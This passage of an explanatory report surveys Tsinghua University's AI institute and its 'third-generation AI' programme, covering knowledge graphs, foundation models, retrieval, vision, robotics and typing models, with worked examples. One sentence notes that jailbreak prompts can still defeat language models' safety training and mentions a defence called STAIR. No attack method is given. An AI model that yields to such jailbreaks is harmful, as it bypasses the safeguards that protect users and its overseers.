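The basic theory group's two broken defences learned from data alone. Third-generation AI also needs knowledge in a form machines can use, which the Knowledge Intelligence centre specialises in.

### Knowledge for machines

When Tsinghua announced the centre in January 2019, it also released THUKC, a free and open platform for "knowledge computing". Xinhua described three resources on it. HowNet is a knowledge graph of word meanings in Chinese and English. XLORE is a graph of facts from Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike. AMiner is an information service for science and technology that covered more than 200 million research papers.

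At the launch, Zhang Bo said the platform was needed because deep learning is limited by its reliance on data, and needs the support of large amounts of high-quality knowledge if AI is to be trustworthy and reliable. This is the central argument for third-generation AI, which the institute presented to the public almost four months later, although the term does not appear in Xinhua's report.

Tsinghua unveiled the platform and the centre together, so the resources must be older than the centre. Some may come from the university's Knowledge Engineering laboratory. According to its page on OpenI, a Chinese platform for AI collaboration, the laboratory has existed since 1996 and builds knowledge graphs. The sources found do not report how many people use THUKC, or whether it has made any AI system more robust or easier to explain.

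A single fact can show what such a platform might contribute. Suppose an encyclopedia contains the sentence "Hangzhou is the capital of Zhejiang". A program finds the two names and matches each to an entry in the graph, so that "Hangzhou" refers to the city and not to the warship named after it. It then identifies the relation between them and stores a triple:

(Hangzhou, capital of, Zhejiang)

A person can read this entry, trace it to the article and correct it if it is wrong. A program can also combine it with other entries. If the graph records that Zhejiang is a province of China, the program can apply a simple rule to conclude that Hangzhou is in China, and anyone who doubts the answer can check both facts and the rule.

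A neural network needs the fact as numbers. Zhang and colleagues note in the 2020 review that methods like those for words can also turn knowledge graphs into vectors, but they do not work through a case. One common method, TransE, gives every entity and every relation a vector, and adjusts the vectors until true triples satisfy

h + r ≈ t

Here h is the first entity, r the relation and t the second entity. Suppose that Hangzhou is at (2, 1), "capital of" is (1, 2) and Zhejiang is at (3, 3). Adding "capital of" to Hangzhou gives Zhejiang. If Jiangsu, a neighbouring province, is at (4, 1), the same sum is about 2.2 away from it, so the false claim that Hangzhou is the capital of Jiangsu fits less well. The vectors can also suggest facts that nobody entered. If other facts about Nanjing have placed it at (3, −1), adding "capital of" gives (4, 1), which is Jiangsu, and Nanjing is the capital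 of Jiangsu.

However, a distance between vectors is only a score. It cannot be traced back to an article, and a false claim can score well by accident. Converting the graph to vectors therefore makes its knowledge easier for a network to use but harder for a person to check, which is a real drawback for a programme that aims to make AI explainable.

### Foundation models and Zhipu AI

The Foundation Model centre has broader aims. According to Tsinghua University, it will explore the frontier of foundation models and promote their use in many fields. Wang Xiqin, the university's president, called them crucial to developing general AI. He asked the centre to balance theoretical with applied research, and development with security. Wu Jianping, who leads Tsinghua's institute for network sciences, also hoped for breakthroughs in security.

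Zhang Bo attended the launch, but the university's announcement does not mention third-generation AI, explainability or knowledge graphs. Of the topics it does mention, security is the closest to his programme. Nothing in the launch speeches suggests that the institute founded the centre to carry out the 2020 plan, though such speeches are a poor guide to research.

A representative of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of language models, spoke at the centre's launch and expressed support for its work. The company also has a broader connection with the university, which The Wire China (2026) calls "the institution behind Zhipu AI". Neither source describes an agreement between the company and the centre, and it would be wrong to count Zhipu's models as the centre's output.

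No source found for this report describes a safety result from the centre's leaders in 2025 or 2026. The closest is LegalAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark for language-model agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. It measures how well they do legal work, where a confidently stated mistake can do serious harm. It can reveal unreliable behaviour but doesn't correct it. Huang Minlie, one of the centre's deputy directors, is the last of the paper's 13 authors. Several of the others regularly publish with THUIR, Tsinghua's information retrieval group, so the benchmark is at most partly the centre's work.

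### Do language models fulfil the programme?

The 2020 review appeared before large language models became everyday tools, but its account of machine translation describes the principle behind them. A network turns the words of a Chinese sentence x into vectors and then produces an English sentence y one word at a time:

p(y | x) = Π_j p(y_j | x, y_<j)

The probability of a translation is the product of the probabilities of its words. The probability of each word y_j depends on the Chinese sentence and the English words already chosen, y_<j. If the network gives "the" a probability of 0.9, "dog" 0.8 and "sleeps" 0.5, the probability of "the dog sleeps" is 0.36. A large language model uses the same formula, with the user's prompt in place of the Chinese sentence.

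Language models therefore have a single-space design. They also need less help than predicted in the review. A model trained on enough text about Hangzhou can name the province whose capital it is, even if nobody has built a triple for that fact.

They also depart from the programme here, because inside the model the fact has no entry of its own that a person could read or correct. In a knowledge graph, an editor could change the fact by replacing the triple, but changing it in the model takes special techniques known as knowledge editing. THUIR's researchers published at least two papers on these techniques in 2025.

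Zhang and colleagues also set a condition on a system's behaviour rather than its design. A single-space system would move towards third-generation AI only if researchers made it more explainable and robust. They thought neural translation failed this test because, although it made fewer errors than older methods, it could still make serious ones that nobody could explain. They proposed building knowledge of language into the training.

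They expected the problem to be worse in larger models. When a model has billions of parameters but limited data, many different settings fit the training examples equally well but give very different results on new ones. Language models have since become far more capable, but hostile prompts can still defeat their safety training, as shown by the jailbreaks that Zhu Jun's group tried to prevent with STAIR. These models therefore match the single-space design but do not yet achieve its purpose.

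The review also stated that deep learning had reached a bottleneck and that its faults had begun to show as early as 2014. Neural models have since found proofs that mathematicians had sought for years. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, has verified many of them.

This partly supports both sides. Neural networks can evidently find long chains of exact reasoning, which the review treated as the strength of symbolic methods. But mathematicians still rely on a symbolic program for certainty, and a network that proposes steps for such a program to check looks rather like the dual-space model. The review also mainly criticised neural networks for their fragility. Its example of the bottleneck was the photograph of the Alps that a network mistook for a dog, and finding a difficult proof doesn't show that a network can resist that kind of attack.

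### Search and big data

Information retrieval offers another way to combine a language model with knowledge that people can read. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. An editor can then update a document without changing the model, and a user can check the source of an answer. However, a bad search can mislead the model. In 2025 THUIR's researchers published a training method meant to make models robust to bad search results, and in 2026 they published one for detecting false statements by examining both a model's answer and its reasoning.

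The group's work on explainability is older. Its paper on recommending products for reasons that users can understand won the Test of Time Award at SIGIR 2024, a leading conference on information retrieval. The method analyses opinions in short phrases to connect recommendations to features that people care about.

All this fits the programme well, but the match is an inference. Ma Shaoping founded THUIR in the 1990s, long before THUAI existed, and none of the sources found documents a retrieval centre under the institute.

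The Big Data Intelligence centre exists, but no source found describes a project it has completed. Xinhua reported that it would develop a new, "people-oriented" generation of computing with big data, and Zhang Bo said it would improve the theory of data intelligence and work with industry. Neither statement mentions third-generation AI. The centre's plan to draw on cognitive science is similar only in aim to the review's discussion of how the brain combines perception with thought.

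### Vision, robots and people

Vision has a much clearer link to the programme. THUAI opened a Visual Intelligence Research Center, directed by Deng Zhidong, on 21 June 2019, according to *Tsinghua University established the Visual Intelligence Research Center* (2019), an article credited to China Daily on the website of the company ADVANCE.AI. This is the only source found for the centre, and the company used it to promote its fraud-detection products. But the company had little reason to invent the centre or its director, and the article names senior Tsinghua figures who attended the launch.

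Six THUAI centres are on record, including this one, which was the institute's seventh according to the article. If that is right, THUAI has opened at least nine, because the centres for big data and foundation models came later, and at least three remain unidentified.

The centre was to study "trusted and safe machine vision" and apply it in manufacturing and medicine. Deng, its director, made the connection to the programme himself when he called the launch a starting point for research on the third generation of visual AI. In Tsinghua University's *Zhidong DENG*, he similarly describes his team's goal as AI with "understandability, common sense, and knowledge reasoning capability".

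Deng's best-documented work concerns self-driving cars. He and his colleagues produced DrivingStereo, a large collection of road scenes for stereo matching, which estimates distance by comparing the views from two cameras. The distance Z follows from the shift d between the positions of the same point in the two pictures:

Z = f · B / d

Here f is the focal length and B is the gap between the cameras. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of half a metre, a shift of 10 pixels means an object is 50 metres away. If the system measures 9 pixels by mistake, the estimate grows to almost 56 metres. Small matching errors can therefore matter a great deal on a road, and a large collection of real scenes helps researchers find and reduce them.

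However, the conference that published DrivingStereo ended on the day the centre opened, so the work is not the centre's achievement. DrivingStereo also supplies data, whereas the programme is distinctive in requiring knowledge. SegStereo, an earlier project of Deng's, is closer to the programme because it uses information about what the objects in a scene are to improve depth estimates, much as the review proposes using knowledge to guide perception.

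The review gives Triple-GAN, a system of three networks, as an example of learning what objects are. One network generates a picture to fit a label, such as "dog", another assigns labels to real pictures, and the third is trained to distinguish the resulting picture-label pairs from genuine labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues report that the system learned a representation of objects that also improved its labelling, and they call this "intrinsic" meaning. The claim is hard to reconcile with their view that deep learning finds only fragments. A picture that looks right also does not prove that a network has separated a dog's legs from its head.

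The sources found do not document a THUAI centre for robotics. The nearest work is by Sun Fuchun, who used neural networks to control robot arms whose exact mechanics were unknown. His controllers adapt to the arm, and one includes an "observer", which estimates quantities that the sensors do not measure. According to his profile from Tsinghua University, experiments confirmed the theory, and his group built two test rigs for flexible arms. The paper on the observer won a Korean academic prize in 2003, fifteen years before THUAI opened.

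This work can be linked, by inference, to the review's call for machines that learn by interaction. Zhang and colleagues list incomplete sensing and the gap between simulation and reality among the unsolved problems of reinforcement learning, and Sun's controllers had to deal with both missing measurements and real machines. But keeping an arm on course is easier than learning by trial and error what to do with it. The review's experiments on such learning were in computer games, where the team used knowledge of the game to reduce the number of actions a program had to consider. If Tsinghua pursues such learning in real robots, the work may well take place outside THUAI, at the Institute for Embodied Intelligence and Robotics, which the university inaugurated in November 2025.

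Research from the group led by the human-computer interaction centre's director has reached far more people. Shi Weinan, a researcher in the group, developed a model of how accurately people control their fingers when typing. Sogou, one of THUAI's original company partners, adopted the model in its software for entering Chinese text. Tsinghua University reports more than 600 million users and about 90 billion characters of input a day, and says the model helped the software offer better corrections.

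The model applies Bayes's rule to typing:

P(key | touch) ∝ P(touch | key) · P(key)

For example, suppose someone types "d" and "g" with an unclear touch in between, closer to "i" than to "o". The touch alone might favour "i" by 0.6 to 0.4. If the earlier words make "dog" four times as likely as "dig", or 0.8 to 0.2, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.12 for "dig" and 0.32 for "dog". The software should therefore choose "dog", which has a probability of about 73%. Shi also designed a keyboard for blind people that corrects individual characters and significantly reduces errors.

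The group also worked with Alibaba on SmartTouch, which makes smartphones easier for disabled people to use. The project began in 2018 and went through two main versions. Tsinghua University reported that by April 2020 it had won a public-interest award and had a software agent with some ability to understand what is on the screen.

The group's research overview, Tsinghua University's *研究方向 / Research*, states that combining prior knowledge about users with data makes it easier to explain how a system infers their intentions. This resembles the 2020 formula of knowledge plus data, and the review recommends Bayesian methods for the same purpose. The institute does not appear to have tied the centre to third-generation AI, so the connection is again an inference, but a strong one, because the typing model uses knowledge and data together in a product that people rely on every day.
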